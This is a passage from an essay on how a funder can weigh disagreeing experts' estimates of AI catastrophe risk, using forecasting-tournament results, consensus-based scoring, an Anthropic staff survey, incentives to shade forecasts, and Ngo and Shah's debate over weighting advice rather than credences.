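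The tournament offers the most direct evidence on whether short-run accuracy carries over to long-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the settled short-run questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This means that nobody can currently defend a high or low estimate of extinction risk by saying that the better forecasters hold it. Short-run skill may still help with long-run questions, because good forecasters might know more about the distant future and still disagree about it. A score based on 38 questions also depends a good deal on luck, which would hide a modest link.

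She can allow for the gap with a rough calculation. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that skill on short-run AI questions carries over to forecasting catastrophe, and that otherwise the two are unrelated. She starts by giving equal weight to her two experts, who put the risk at 99% and 5%, and then a short-run result favours the first by 2 to 1. The first expert's weight should rise from 50% to 67% on short-run questions. On catastrophe it should rise only to 0.2 × 67% + 0.8 × 50%, or about 53%, which moves her estimate of the risk from 52% to 55%. Even an overwhelming record on short-run questions could not raise the expert's weight on catastrophe above 60%. The 20% is invented, but any low figure would limit the weight in a similar way.

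Better questions could raise that ceiling. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in two groups, one that put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and one that put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. Because the participants themselves said these answers would bear on their long-run dispute, the listener doesn't have to guess how relevant a benchmark score is to extinction.

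Another approach scores forecasters on how well they predict other people's opinions rather than events. Participants in the tournament predicted what the other forecasters would say, in the hope that doing this well requires understanding their arguments. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that those who did it best gave much lower risks. Superforecasters in the top fifth put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4%, and those in the bottom fifth at 7%. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The essay takes this as a sign that people who understand their opponents best see less danger. But people often assume that others think as they do, and someone who puts the risk at 32% and assumes this will guess badly when most people's estimates are far lower. The measure may therefore partly reward having a typical opinion.

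*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a research proposal for new kinds of forecasting tournament, says that long-term debates tend to stall because "we lack reliable ways to weigh clashing claims". More of the 2022 tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. Either result will be evidence about who understands AI timelines, and only indirectly about who is right on whether AI will kill everyone.

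## Agreement with other experts as a sign of accuracy

The grantmaker can't wait until 2100 to find out which experts were right, but she can compare their answers today. On many kinds of question, the people whose answers are closest to everyone else's are also the most accurate. This is because accurate people mostly give the right answers, and therefore the same ones, while less accurate people make mistakes on different questions from one another.

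Suppose three judges each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. A is right on 90, B on 80 and C on 60. A and B should both be right on 72 questions (0.9 × 0.8) and both wrong on 2 (0.1 × 0.2), so they should agree on 74. By the same calculation, A and C should agree on 58, and B and C on 56. Someone who knew none of the answers could therefore rank the three correctly by averaging each judge's agreement with the other two.

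Now suppose that B and C copy all their answers from the same book. They always agree with each other, however often the book is wrong.

| Situation | Accuracy of A, B and C | Average agreement with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90%, 80%, 60% | 66%, 65%, 57% |
| B and C copy a book that is right 60% of the time | 90%, 60%, 60% | 58%, 79%, 79% |
| B and C copy a book that is right 40% of the time | 90%, 40%, 40% | 42%, 71%, 71% |

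A is still the best judge but now looks like the worst, even when the book is right more often than not.

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, derive the general rule. If one judge is right with probability *p*, another is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability:

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

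Raising *p*, an expert's chance of being right, by 0.1 changes their chance of agreeing with another person by 0.1 × (2*q* − 1), where *q* is the other person's chance of being right. This is an increase only if *q* is above one half. Agreeing with another person is therefore a sign of accuracy only if that person is right more often than not. When an expert is compared with a whole group, the other members must be right more than half the time on average.

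The researchers also simulated groups of ten judges whose errors were correlated. When the average judge was right more than half the time, judges who agreed more with the others still tended to be more accurate in almost every simulation, though the link was weaker. The exception was when there were very few questions and the judges' errors were as correlated as possible. But these simulations gave everyone's errors the same degree of correlation. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that the link can fail when some subgroups share more errors than others, as B and C do.

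### Tests on doctors and forecasters

Kurvers and colleagues tested the rule on four sets of real judgments for which they knew the right answers. They ranked people once by average agreement with the others and once by accuracy, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Judges | Task | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | Find breast cancer in 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
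| 40 dermatologists | Find skin cancer in 108 images | 0.83 |
| 90 forecasters | Predict 94 geopolitical events | 0.84 |
| 99 members of a general-knowledge study | Say which of two cities is larger, 1,000 times | 0.84 |

Bad judges went wrong in many different ways, so only the good judges resembled one another. The people with the highest agreement on one set of cases did substantially better than average on another, and a small number of cases was enough to identify them. The results were similar for the forecasters' percentages and their yes-or-no answers.

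People who agreed with the majority were more accurate only on cases that the majority got right. The researchers call the other cases "wicked". Among 155 mammograms, wicked cases are rare enough that a radiologist's agreement with others still indicates accuracy overall. The grantmaker could also learn something from an expert's agreement with others on dozens of ordinary questions. But whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a single question, and she can't tell in advance whether it is wicked.

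### Distance from the consensus

Organisers of forecasting tournaments face the grantmaker's problem on a smaller scale, because they want to know who is good before any question has resolved. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski et al., 2017) proposes scoring each forecast against a stand-in for the outcome, usually the crowd's combined forecast. If the crowd's forecast is 20%, a forecaster at 30% scores (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01 and one at 90% scores 0.49.

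This works well when the crowd is right about the probability. If an event really has a probability *q*, someone who forecasts *x* can expect a Brier score of:

(*x* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term is the same for everyone, so ranking people by their distance from *q* ranks them by expected accuracy. This ranking also depends less on luck than one based on outcomes. When an event with a 20% chance happens, a forecaster who said 90% scores better than one who correctly said 20%. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* makes this point in arguing that crowd forecasts can be a less noisy standard than outcomes.

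Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, report that similarity to peers can pick out talented forecasters before any event resolves, though they regard past accuracy as the best predictor of future accuracy. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023), Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 40 ways to identify good forecasters and sorted them into five kinds. They list the kinds roughly in order of how closely they go with skill:

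1. Accuracy on past questions
2. Closeness to other people's forecasts
3. Behaviour, such as how often someone updates a forecast
4. Psychological traits, such as reasoning ability and open-mindedness
5. Expertise, including education, publications and knowledge of the subject

Expertise ranked lower than the grantmaker might have expected. But across all the measures that don't use outcomes, the median correlation with accuracy was only 0.20, much weaker than the 0.84 for the geopolitical forecasters. She should therefore treat closeness to the consensus as one clue among several.

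Agreement with other forecasters has been a poor guide to accuracy on at least one AI question. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold, and the median expert gave it 8.6%. Someone who said 50% would have looked inaccurate when judged by agreement with either group, but would have been closer to the outcome, since AI later reached the gold-medal standard.

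| Forecast | Score against the superforecasters' 2.3% | Brier score once AI had won gold |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6% | 0.004 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Anyone who weighted experts by how closely they agreed with the superforecasters would have given less weight to the better forecast. Including the tournament's other resolved AI questions would not have helped, because the superforecasters erred in the same direction on those too.

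### Answers that are more popular than people expect

A minority can be right because it knows something that the majority doesn't. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, give the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most say yes, because it is a large, famous city. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting answers by confidence doesn't help, because both sides are about equally confident.

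The researchers' solution is to ask people for their own answer and for the share of others they expect to give each answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to say yes, because they can see why others would make the mistake. Fewer people say yes than predicted, so the "surprisingly popular" answer is no.

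The underlying model has two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know these two figures but not which world they live in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. If the true share is 60%, yes gets fewer votes than predicted and no gets more, although yes still has the majority. Prelec and colleagues prove that if people reason as the model assumes, the method always selects the answer best supported by the available evidence. They also prove that no method using only votes and confidence can do this.

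On 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions for which people also gave their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than voting weighted by confidence. The gain ranged from 48% fewer errors on state capitals to 14% fewer on general knowledge.

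The art results most resemble the AI dispute. The average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counted that shared knowledge again with every vote. A panel on AI risk could make the same mistake if each member starts from the fact that most predicted disasters never happen.

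The grantmaker could ask 100 AI researchers whether the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 10%, and how many of the others they expect to say yes. If 40 say yes and the average prediction was 25, yes is the "surprisingly popular" answer because more researchers gave it than the group predicted. She wouldn't need to wait for an outcome to use this method, and it can favor the worried researchers' answer even though they are a minority.

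But the model assumes people know how opinion would divide if each answer were true. Americans have a fair idea of how many people would mistake Philadelphia for a state capital, but nobody knows how many AI researchers would be worried if AI were going to cause a catastrophe, or how many would be if it weren't. People may also have an outdated idea of what their colleagues think. Before the online panic of September 2026, many people would have underestimated how many leading researchers gave odds of 10% or more, so "above 10%" might have been surprisingly popular only because they hadn't heard what their colleagues thought. Prelec and colleagues warn that the method can't make up for incomplete or misleading evidence.

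### Why experts on AI may agree

Agreement among people with the same sources is worth less than it seems, as with the two judges who copied a book. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging *n* experts cancels out only as much error as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, ten experts provide about as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred provide about as much as 3.3. After consulting ten experts with the same background, the grantmaker would learn more from one expert with a different background than from ninety more like the first ten.

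Experts who rely on the same sources can all be right. Doctors who agree that smoking causes cancer have mostly relied on the same studies, and they are right because the studies are good. Their agreement adds little evidence beyond the studies, but a patient who can't read the studies can still learn the findings from the doctors. The grantmaker should ask what the agreement among AI experts rests on. If most of them cite the same few arguments, she needs to evaluate those arguments, not hundreds of separate opinions.

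Experts can also defer to one another in a circle. Suppose three of them start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and one finds evidence that doubles the odds. She should move to 2 to 9, or 18%. A colleague sees this and doubles his own odds, and a third expert follows him. If the first expert then treats the third's change as new evidence, she doubles her odds again and reaches 31%. After another round she reaches 47%, although the group still has only one piece of evidence. Asking for inside-view credences helps with the double counting of blended opinions, but it may not prevent this problem, because an expert who accepts a colleague's technical argument without checking it may sincerely regard it as their own reasoning.

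Selection into a field can produce agreement even if experts never speak to one another. In the PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 16% of all respondents. The specialists know the arguments best, but people who already believed in God were also more likely to choose the subject.

A field that studies AI risk could form in the same way. Suppose 1,000 students hear about the danger and 200 find it convincing. If 30% of those 200 enter the field and 2% of the other 800 do, the field gets 60 worried people and 16 who aren't. About 79% of its members would then be worried before they had done any research.

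Agreement is more informative when it is between groups that select their members differently. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median AGI dates given by AI experts and superforecasters were only three years apart. Superforecasters are selected for accuracy on many subjects, so a shared selection effect is less likely to explain the agreement, though this doesn't rule out a shared error like the one in 2022.

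### The Anthropic survey

In August 2026 Anthropic put many of the same questions to its own staff and to the American public. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The question was about what would be technically possible, not whether anyone would use AI that way.

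Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a summary in Korean, describes the survey design. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Half were asked about 2027 and half about 2030. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all departments and did not weight their answers. The public could answer "don't know", while staff could only skip a question. The researchers excluded the "don't know" answers.

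| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| A suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

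The 91% is a share of people, not a probability. An employee who thought a Nobel-level discovery slightly more likely than not could have given the same answer as one who was certain. The survey therefore shows that Anthropic's staff agree much more than the public does, but not how confident they are.

One reading is that staff have better information, because they build the technology and use it all day. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. People who have watched AI take over much of their own work have evidence about the pace of change that most Americans lack. The public also moved slightly towards the staff's view. When Morning Consult repeated the question in September with 7,613 adults, the figure had risen from 39% to 44%.

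Another finding by Sacher and colleagues seems to support this reading. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. According to Park's summary, the researchers concluded that the groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, not in their theories of the labour market. But a company that attracted people with high expectations of AI would show the same pattern, so the finding isn't evidence against selection.

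The selection explanation is that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to apply to Anthropic, get hired and stay. Selection alone could raise the share who expect a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to 91% if those people were about 16 times as likely as others to end up on the staff. That is a large factor, but Anthropic is an unusual employer. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, writes that the company built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity, and describes a staff of true believers, effective altruists and people hoping to gain from its stock market flotation. If better information alone would have raised the share to 75%, a factor of only 3.4 would be enough for selection to explain the rest of the increase.

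Staff also hear regularly from the same person, chief executive Dario Amodei, who leads them through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole company, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). If many employees took their expectations from him, the 91% partly reflects one person's forecast counted many times.

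Both readings are probably partly true. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, which counts slightly against the information reading, since inside knowledge should show up there first. But staff also reported much larger time savings, and those reports come from experience. Anthropic could separate the two effects by surveying new employees on their first day and again a year later. A rise during the year would suggest learning, which is the part that counts under Trammell's rule for unusual beliefs, although the chief executive's talks could also cause it.

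Until someone does this, the grantmaker can estimate how likely a figure as high as 91% would be if AI were not going to make such a discovery possible by 2030, and how likely if it were. Suppose she puts the first at 70%, because of selection, and the second at 95%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 to 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1, which should move her from 50% to 58%, whereas treating the staff as 1,334 independent judges would have made her practically certain.

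She would also get a different consensus from another group. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about a wider panel of experts, reports that the panel gave an average 23% chance to a rapid-progress scenario by 2030, though a commenter disputes that summary of the results. The scenario is much more demanding than one Nobel-level discovery, since AI would also have to outcompete every human software engineer and write prize-worthy novels. Someone who gave it 60% would be far from the panel's average but might be quite close to the average among an AI company's employees. The grantmaker must choose a group before she can call anyone an outlier, and her choice may determine which experts she gives more weight.

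### When experts know that their beliefs set their standing

So far we have assumed that experts report what they believe. If they learn that the grantmaker trusts people whose credences seem plausible to her or are close to the consensus, they have a reason to report something else. Under a score based on squared distance from the consensus, a forecaster who expects the consensus to be 20% gets the best expected score by reporting 20%, whatever her own credence is.

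The economist Canice Prendergast analysed this problem inside companies in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). A manager wants a worker to investigate something but can't directly measure how well he has done it, so she rewards him when his report closely matches what she has found herself. If he has no idea what she found, his best guess is his own honest finding, so the reward encourages careful work. If he has some idea, he moves his report towards her opinion. Stronger rewards make him work harder but less honest, and the manager loses the independent information she was paying for.

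An expert who depends on grants has a similar incentive to state a credence close to the grantmaker's. Suppose his own credence is 40% and he knows that the grantmaker's is 10%. If he cares equally about staying close to both figures, he will say 25%. The grantmaker will find him more reasonable than if he had said 40%, and will take his figure as partial confirmation of her own. The effect is strongest when she has made her opinion public.

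In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen argue that a professional forecaster who wants to seem well informed has a reason to move towards the prevailing view, even when clients will eventually see the outcome. Suppose everyone starts from 2050 as the date for AGI, and a forecaster's private research points to 2030. She gives the two equal weight, so her honest forecast is 2040. Clients who know how she works can then tell that her research pointed to 2030. But she expects the answer to be 2040, so she wants them to think her research pointed there. She can create that impression by forecasting 2045.

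Shading a forecast works only while clients take forecasts at face value. Once clients expect shading, they correct for it, and in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model forecasts then become vague instead of biased. A vague forecast such as "some time in the next few decades" gives a grantmaker little evidence about either AI or the expert.

In a contest with one prize, forecasters have the opposite incentive, which is to give an answer that few others give. Suppose 20 of them will say 2045, which has a 30% chance of being the closest guess, and none will say 2030, which has a 10% chance. A newcomer who also says 2045 has a 30% chance of sharing the prize 21 ways, so she can expect 1.4% of it on average. If she says 2030, she can expect 10%, even though she thinks that answer is less likely to be right. An expert may reason this way if she hopes to become famous for having predicted AI early or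 for having stayed sceptical.

The grantmaker would need to know which incentive an expert faces before she could correct for it. Experts who apply to cautious funders will tend to sound more moderate than they are, and those who compete for attention more extreme. Some do both, and may give different figures in a grant application and on a podcast. Employees may also have shaded their answers to the Anthropic survey, since their employer was asking about its own product.

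Prelec and colleagues describe a partial remedy called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards people for predicting others' answers accurately and for giving answers that prove more common than people predicted. In the imagined poll of 100 researchers, where 40 said yes and the average prediction was 25, a yes would earn about log(40 ÷ 25) = 0.47 and a no about log(60 ÷ 75) = −0.22. The minority does better than the majority, so joining the larger side isn't enough to gain. Under the method's assumptions, honest answers earn the most. But the method works only if the experts care more about their score than about what the grantmaker will think of them.

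She can reduce the pressure more simply by asking for credences before she reveals her own, and by asking for the reasons behind them. An anonymous survey would reduce it further, but then she couldn't use anyone's answer to decide how much weight to give that person.

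## Weighting an expert's beliefs or an expert's advice

Track records, coherence and agreement with other experts are signs of how accurate an expert's beliefs are. But the grantmaker wants accurate beliefs only to help her decide how to spend her money. Ngo argues that she should therefore weight experts by how good their advice would be. He thinks accurate credences are only a proxy for good advice, and often a poor one.

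### Accurate forecasters and useful advisers

Ngo illustrates this with an imaginary version of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who correctly predicts very early that computing power will drive AI progress because he thinks everything is determined in advance and individuals can't affect the future. His forecasts are excellent, but he has no idea which grants would make a difference. Similarly, someone who never believes extreme claims will be right far more often than wrong. But extreme claims are the most likely to lead to extreme opportunities, so one or two mistakes could outweigh all the correct answers.

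An expert with inaccurate credences can still give good advice. Someone who gives nanotechnology a 90% chance of arriving within a decade is badly overconfident if 50% is the better estimate, but people with either credence will probably recommend working on nanotechnology or its safety.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a paper on AI forecasting, contains an example in which the less accurate of two forecasters makes more money. An event has a 60% chance of happening, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 50 cents. Forecaster A thinks the contract is overpriced and bets against the event, while B thinks it is underpriced and buys it.

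| Forecaster | Stated credence | Expected Brier score | Bet | Expected profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0.26 | Against | −$0.10 |
| B | 90% | 0.33 | For | +$0.10 |

B profits because she is on the right side of the market price, although her credence is further from the truth. If she also chose how much to bet, she might use the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for the stake that makes money grow fastest over many bets. She would then stake 80% of her money each time, when a 60% chance justifies only 20%, and her money would typically shrink by about a quarter with each bet. An overconfident adviser may therefore be better at identifying which projects to fund than at judging how much to give them.

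### Ngo's policy approach

Ngo wrote an essay after the exchange with Shah that turned this idea into a general method for using several worldviews, which are connected sets of beliefs from which people derive both predictions and advice. The method is for people who can't merge the worldviews into one, perhaps because they lack the time or don't understand them well enough. He called it the policy approach and compared it with the usual practice of averaging credences.

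| Step | Averaging credences | Policy approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Estimate how accurate each worldview is, from its record | Estimate how useful each worldview's advice is, from its record |
| 2 | Combine the credences for each important claim | Find out which decisions matter most on each worldview |
| 3 | Use the combined credences to make decisions | Combine the advice into one strategy, giving each worldview most influence where it is useful and the decision matters most to it |

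The simplest version for a funder is to give each expert a share of the budget. Shah mentioned two costly projects that seemed worthwhile on Yudkowsky's view: paying relevant people millions of dollars to spend a week engaging with the arguments about AI, and trying to develop whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) before AGI. Ngo said he would endorse projects like these as long as they did little harm according to other worldviews. He could do so without first settling on a probability of doom.

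A student can't divide a career in this way. For such choices, Ngo suggests giving each adviser a number of votes to cast in the areas they consider most important. The student then follows whoever cast the most votes in the relevant area. Ngo applies this to whole areas because advisers who controlled alternate steps of the same plan might undermine one another.

He gives five reasons for preferring this approach to averaging credences:

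1. Averaging each answer separately loses the connections between an expert's answers.
2. Experts may disagree about what to estimate, and their estimates may have no common unit. Multiplying all of one person's values by 1,000 wouldn't change that person's choices, but it would give them 1,000 times as much influence over a total.
3. Some worldviews contain good advice, such as a set of principles that tend to work out well, without producing accurate predictions.
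4. Others produce accurate predictions without good advice.
5. Many other people seem as trustworthy as you are, so averaging with all of them would leave your own judgment with almost no influence.

The last reason matters little to the grantmaker, who has hardly any worldview of her own on AI. The second matters if her experts differ in their values as well as their beliefs. One proposed remedy is to rescale everyone's values to the same average and spread, but the result then depends on how finely someone divides the options. For example, a weekend in Paris could count as one option, or as several if each train and flight counts separately.

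### Averaging answers one at a time

Ngo illustrates the first problem with two worldviews about applying to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On worldview A, you will very likely get in but will very likely regret going. On worldview B, you have almost no chance of getting in but would very likely be happy there. If "very likely" means 90% and "almost no chance" means 10%, both worldviews give you a 9% chance of getting in and being happy. Averaging the two worldviews' probabilities separately for each question gives you a 50% chance of getting in and a 50% chance of being happy if you do. Multiplying these averages gives 25%, nearly three times what either worldview implies.

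Averaging the chance of success and the payoff separately can also make an option look worse than it should. In the comments under Trammell's post on deference, Ngo imagined a plan that you think is likely to work and experts think is unlikely to work. You also expect a larger payoff than they do if it works.

| | You | Experts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the plan works | 90% | 10% | 50% |
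| Earnings if it works | $1,000 | $100 | $550 |
| Expected value | $900 | $10 | $455 |

If you average the chances and the earnings separately and then multiply, you value the plan at 0.5 × $550 = $275. If you first work out what the plan is worth on each view and then average, you get $455. Ngo concluded that people should very rarely use all-things-considered credences to make decisions.

Trammell replied that ordinary conditional probabilities already handle cases like this. Suppose something sticking out of the ground is either a box of treasure or a huge boulder, and a box would be easier to dig up. To decide whether to dig, you multiply the chance that it is treasure by the chance of digging it up *if* it is treasure, and by the treasure's value. Both probabilities can be all-things-considered ones.

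The same method gives the right answer for Ngo's plan. The combined chance of success is 50%, and your view contributes 45 percentage points of that, so if the plan works, there is a 90% chance that your view was right. The expected earnings given success are 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, and half of that is $455. For MIT, the chance of being happy given admission is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%, and half of that is 9%.

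Trammell is right about the mathematics. Ngo accepts in his essay that a careful version of averaging avoids this problem, but he thinks most people use the careless version. That is a good reason to ask experts for conditional estimates, but not to abandon combined credences.

The $455 figure is correct if either your whole view or the experts' whole view is right. If you could instead be right about the chance of success while the experts were right about the earnings, and being right about one were independent of being right about the other, it would be correct to multiply the averages, which gives $275. The grantmaker therefore has to decide whether an expert's opinions on AI timelines, the danger and the available remedies are likely to be right or wrong together.

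### Advice that everyone agrees on

Both worldviews in the MIT example advise against putting much effort into the application, and Ngo thinks any reasonable compromise would follow that advice. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives an example in which unanimity is much less persuasive. Two gentlemen each value winning a duel at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0. They agree to fight because each is at least 85% sure he will win, but at even odds each would expect 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2.

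Gilboa and colleagues call this spurious unanimity, because the men agree only because they hold contradictory beliefs and want opposite results. They add that Howard Raiffa, who wrote an early textbook on decision analysis, noticed the same problem with experts. The experts may all prefer one option while their average beliefs and values favour another, and Raiffa thought it right to follow the averages.

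No procedure avoids this conflict entirely. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved that if a method combines a group's beliefs separately from its values and always respects unanimous preferences, it must take its beliefs from a single person. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the difficulty to more general kinds of preference. Gilboa and colleagues instead require a method to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. They show that the group's probabilities must then be a weighted sum of its members' probabilities, and its values a weighted sum of their values.

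The grantmaker can avoid the conflict by taking only factual estimates from the experts and using her own values. If every expert's estimates imply that one grant does more good than another, the average of those results will also favor that grant. But if one expert backs a grant because it will slow AI down and another because it will speed AI up, their agreement should not reassure her.

### Whether credences change decisions

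Shah's argument that credences matter starts from the pandemic grant, whose long-run value depends on the chance of surviving AI.

| Chance of doom from AI | Chance of surviving AI | Pandemic grant's long-run value, divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 95% | 5% | 20 |
| 99% | 1% | 100 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 10,000 |

Shah had heard that Yudkowsky was at 99.99%. Shah himself was below 50%, so their valuations would differ by a factor of at least 5,000. He thought they would also disagree about what to give people new to AI safety. He guessed that Yudkowsky would give a representative set of existing papers less than a 1% chance of helping someone become an effective researcher. Shah would give them more than 50%, which differs by a factor of over 50.

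Another of Shah's examples was an organisation devoted to solving Yudkowsky's health problems. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky thought he could cut extinction risk by 10 percentage points with more energy and better project management, and that the rest of the field could cut it by only 0.01 points. That would make the organisation 1,000 times as important as all other alignment work. Ngo found these numbers wild and doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much.

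Ngo's factor of two came from a calculation about this organisation. Yudkowsky thought his key claims 90% likely and Ngo thought them 10% likely, so complete deference to Yudkowsky would make the organisation look nine times as valuable as complete deference to Ngo would. But few people defer completely, and someone who halves Yudkowsky's figure for overconfidence, then gives it 30% of the weight and Ngo's figure 70%, would find the organisation only about twice as valuable as someone who defers completely to Ngo (0.205 against 0.1).

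Shah objected that this method could rarely show that one project is much better than another. If supporters of deworming children gave themselves a 70% chance of being right and critics gave them 50%, deworming would look only 1.4 times as good to supporters as to critics. The calculation leaves out how much good the treatment does if the supporters are right. Shah seems clearly correct on this point.

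Much of the remaining gap between Shah and Ngo comes from how far each assumes people defer. Shah compared fully adopting Yudkowsky's view with fully adopting Shah's, while Ngo compared giving Yudkowsky no weight with giving him some. The next table combines one expert's credence of 99.99% with another's of 50%.

| Weight on the expert at 99.99% | Combined chance of surviving AI | Pandemic grant's value, compared with no weight on that expert |
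|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

A weight of 0.3 reduces the grant's value by less than a third. The differences are enormous only when the grantmaker gives the second expert almost no weight.

An expert who thinks something is extremely valuable has a much larger effect on the average. If one expert thinks a project does 1,000 times as much good as everyone else thinks, giving that expert a weight of 10% makes the project look about 100 times as good. Averaging expected values could let one expert whose estimates are very high direct the whole budget. Under the policy approach, that expert would control 10% of it, which Ngo considers an advantage. But if the expert is right, this limit leaves a hugely valuable project underfunded.

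A factor of two can also matter when a project has both benefits and harms. One commenter pointed out that for every strategy in nuclear policy, there is an argument that it might make war more likely or worse. A modest change in the probabilities can turn a good project into a harmful one. Ngo answered that, in AI alignment at least, people who want to do good should avoid projects whose expected benefits are less than twice their expected harms.

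### Many options and limited money

Ngo and Shah also disagreed about how much experts have to compete for influence. With only two options, following one expert means overruling the other, but a funder with thousands of possible grants can look for a set that does well on both experts' views. Ngo expected someone acting for Yudkowsky's worldview to give up influence over most decisions in return for control over the few that seemed crucial. Giving Yudkowsky more weight would then make outcomes only a little worse by the other worldviews' standards.

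Shah replied that everyone wants money and people's time, so one expert's gain is another's loss. Bargaining stops them from wasting resources by working against each other, but it doesn't increase the total. Raising one expert's share from 10% to 20% doubles that expert's resources.

Both can be right if each extra dollar does less good than the last. Suppose each expert judges that the good their projects do grows with the square root of the projects' funding. Doubling one expert's share of the funding from 10% to 20% then increases the good that expert's projects do by 41%, while cutting the other experts' share from 90% to 80% reduces the good their projects do by only about 6%.

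Ngo thought in 2022 that more money would make little difference to AI alignment, because nobody knew how to use it well, but that moving people would make a difference. Shah noted that a funder or community also decides which ideas newcomers meet first, which fellowships they join, and how to use its own political influence. Raising Yudkowsky's weight from 10% to 20% could double the number of people who start with his ideas.

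In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel predicted that many funders, career advisers and people choosing careers would say they highly valued a good estimate of AI risk. They may be right to value one, but that doesn't show that a different estimate would change what they do.

### Shah's and Ngo's scores for signs of a good adviser

Shah described deference as a series of shortcuts. Ideally the grantmaker would compare every possible action and choose the one with the highest expected impact. There are too many to compare, so she considers only the ones that experienced people suggest. Those are also hard to evaluate, so she divides her money among experts according to how much good she expects their recommendations to do. That is hard to estimate too, so she uses a proxy that is easier to judge.

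In a comment thread, Shah gave three proxies scores out of 10 for how easy they are to judge and how closely they correlate with future impact, and Ngo gave some scores of his own. All of these scores are personal guesses, not based on data.

| Proxy | Ease of judging (Shah) | Link with impact (Shah) | Link with impact (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and credences | 5 | 3 | 2 for calibrated credences, or 1 if you already know whether the beliefs were right in direction |
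| Beliefs that are right in direction | No score | No score | 3 |
| Coherence of the worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| How well past advice would have worked | 1, though it varies by field | 7 | No score |

Coherence here means how well a person's whole picture of the world fits together, not just whether their probabilities add up. Ngo rated it highly because he thought that a few projects have most of the impact and that these often require strong, coherent views. Shah agreed that coherence would be a good sign in the general population and rated it 7 for that group. But he thought nearly all the experts anyone would consult were already coherent within their fields, so it did little to distinguish them. Ngo replied that their coherence drops sharply outside conventional topics, for example when machine learning researchers discuss AGI.

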